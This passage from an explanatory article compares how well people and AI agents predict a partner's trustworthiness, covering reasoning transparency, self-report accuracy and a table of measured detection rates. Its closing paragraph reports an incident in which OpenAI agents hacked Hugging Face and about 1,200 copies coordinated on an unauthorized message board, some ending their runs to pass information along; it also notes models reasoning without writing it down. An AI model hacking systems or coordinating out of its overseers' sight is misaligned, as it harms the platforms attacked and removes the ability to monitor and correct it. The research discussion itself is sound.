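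Perrault and Wilder compared the behavior of their three models with the reasons the models wrote. GLM 5.3 shows its full reasoning, and most of the changes in its behavior came with a matching reason in the text. But it also treated a partner differently when that partner spent its spare credits on video games, and the text didn't clearly explain why. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning, which understated or missed several changes in behavior. Levine adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

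Anna's agent would usually see none of this text. It could ask Ben's agent what it intends to do, but models describe themselves badly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about its own tendencies predicted its behavior less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' answers about their own tendencies did (0.35). Couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, learned more from asking their partners than from anything else they tried.

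### The measurements side by side

The table compares the best-supported human figure for each channel with the best one for AI agents. The human figures are Bond and DePaulo's for lies, Foo and colleagues' for faces, the pooled odds ratio from Sparks and colleagues for conversation, Sommerfeld and colleagues' for records, and a calculation from Charness and colleagues' data for incentives. Cells are empty where there is no usable measurement.

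| Channel | Best human figure | Best figure for AI agents | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging single statements | 54% right | 52% right | Roughly, but the share of lies differed |
| Finding a secret liar in a group game | Found in 59% of transcripts | Found in 52% of transcripts | Yes, though there were few games |
| Displays | *r* = 0.14 between looks and behavior | | |
| Conversation before a game | Odds ratio of 2.19 | | |
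| Costly acts | | | |
| Records of past conduct | *r* of about 0.28 | | |
| Incentives alone | 63% right | | |
| Inspecting code | | 88% right | No, people have no code to inspect |
| Inspecting weights | | | |

The 88% figure is for predicting short programs, so it doesn't show that agents can read each other's weights. Comparing it with chance also requires a base rate, since many strategies for the repeated game never defect first.

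### Whether agents are more transparent today

Agents are arguably already easier to predict than people. They resemble one another, so an agent that knows how AI systems usually behave can predict something about one it has never encountered. Stronger models may also be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that stronger models' choices come closer to following a fixed rule based on an underlying belief, so an observer needs less information about each new setting to predict them. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a separate program learned to predict, from a single example of a model's reasoning, how likely the model was to give the same answer again.

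But these results mostly help an observer who can study a model at length or read its reasoning. They also concern what models have in common, while Anna's agent has to predict whether one particular agent, whose instructions it can't see, will send the money back. When researchers have tested agents as partners or opponents with only messages to go on, the agents have done no better than people and perhaps worse.

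Copies of one model may be an exception. In July 2026, during an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Perrault and Wilder suggest that the agents may have cared about the group or shared its goals. Because the agents were near-duplicates, they may also have found it easy to guess where the others would look for messages. The students in Manson and colleagues' surprise game also assumed that their partners would choose as they did, but this did not help them. The same assumption could be right nearly every time for identical copies, but Anna's agent would first need proof that Ben's agent was a copy.
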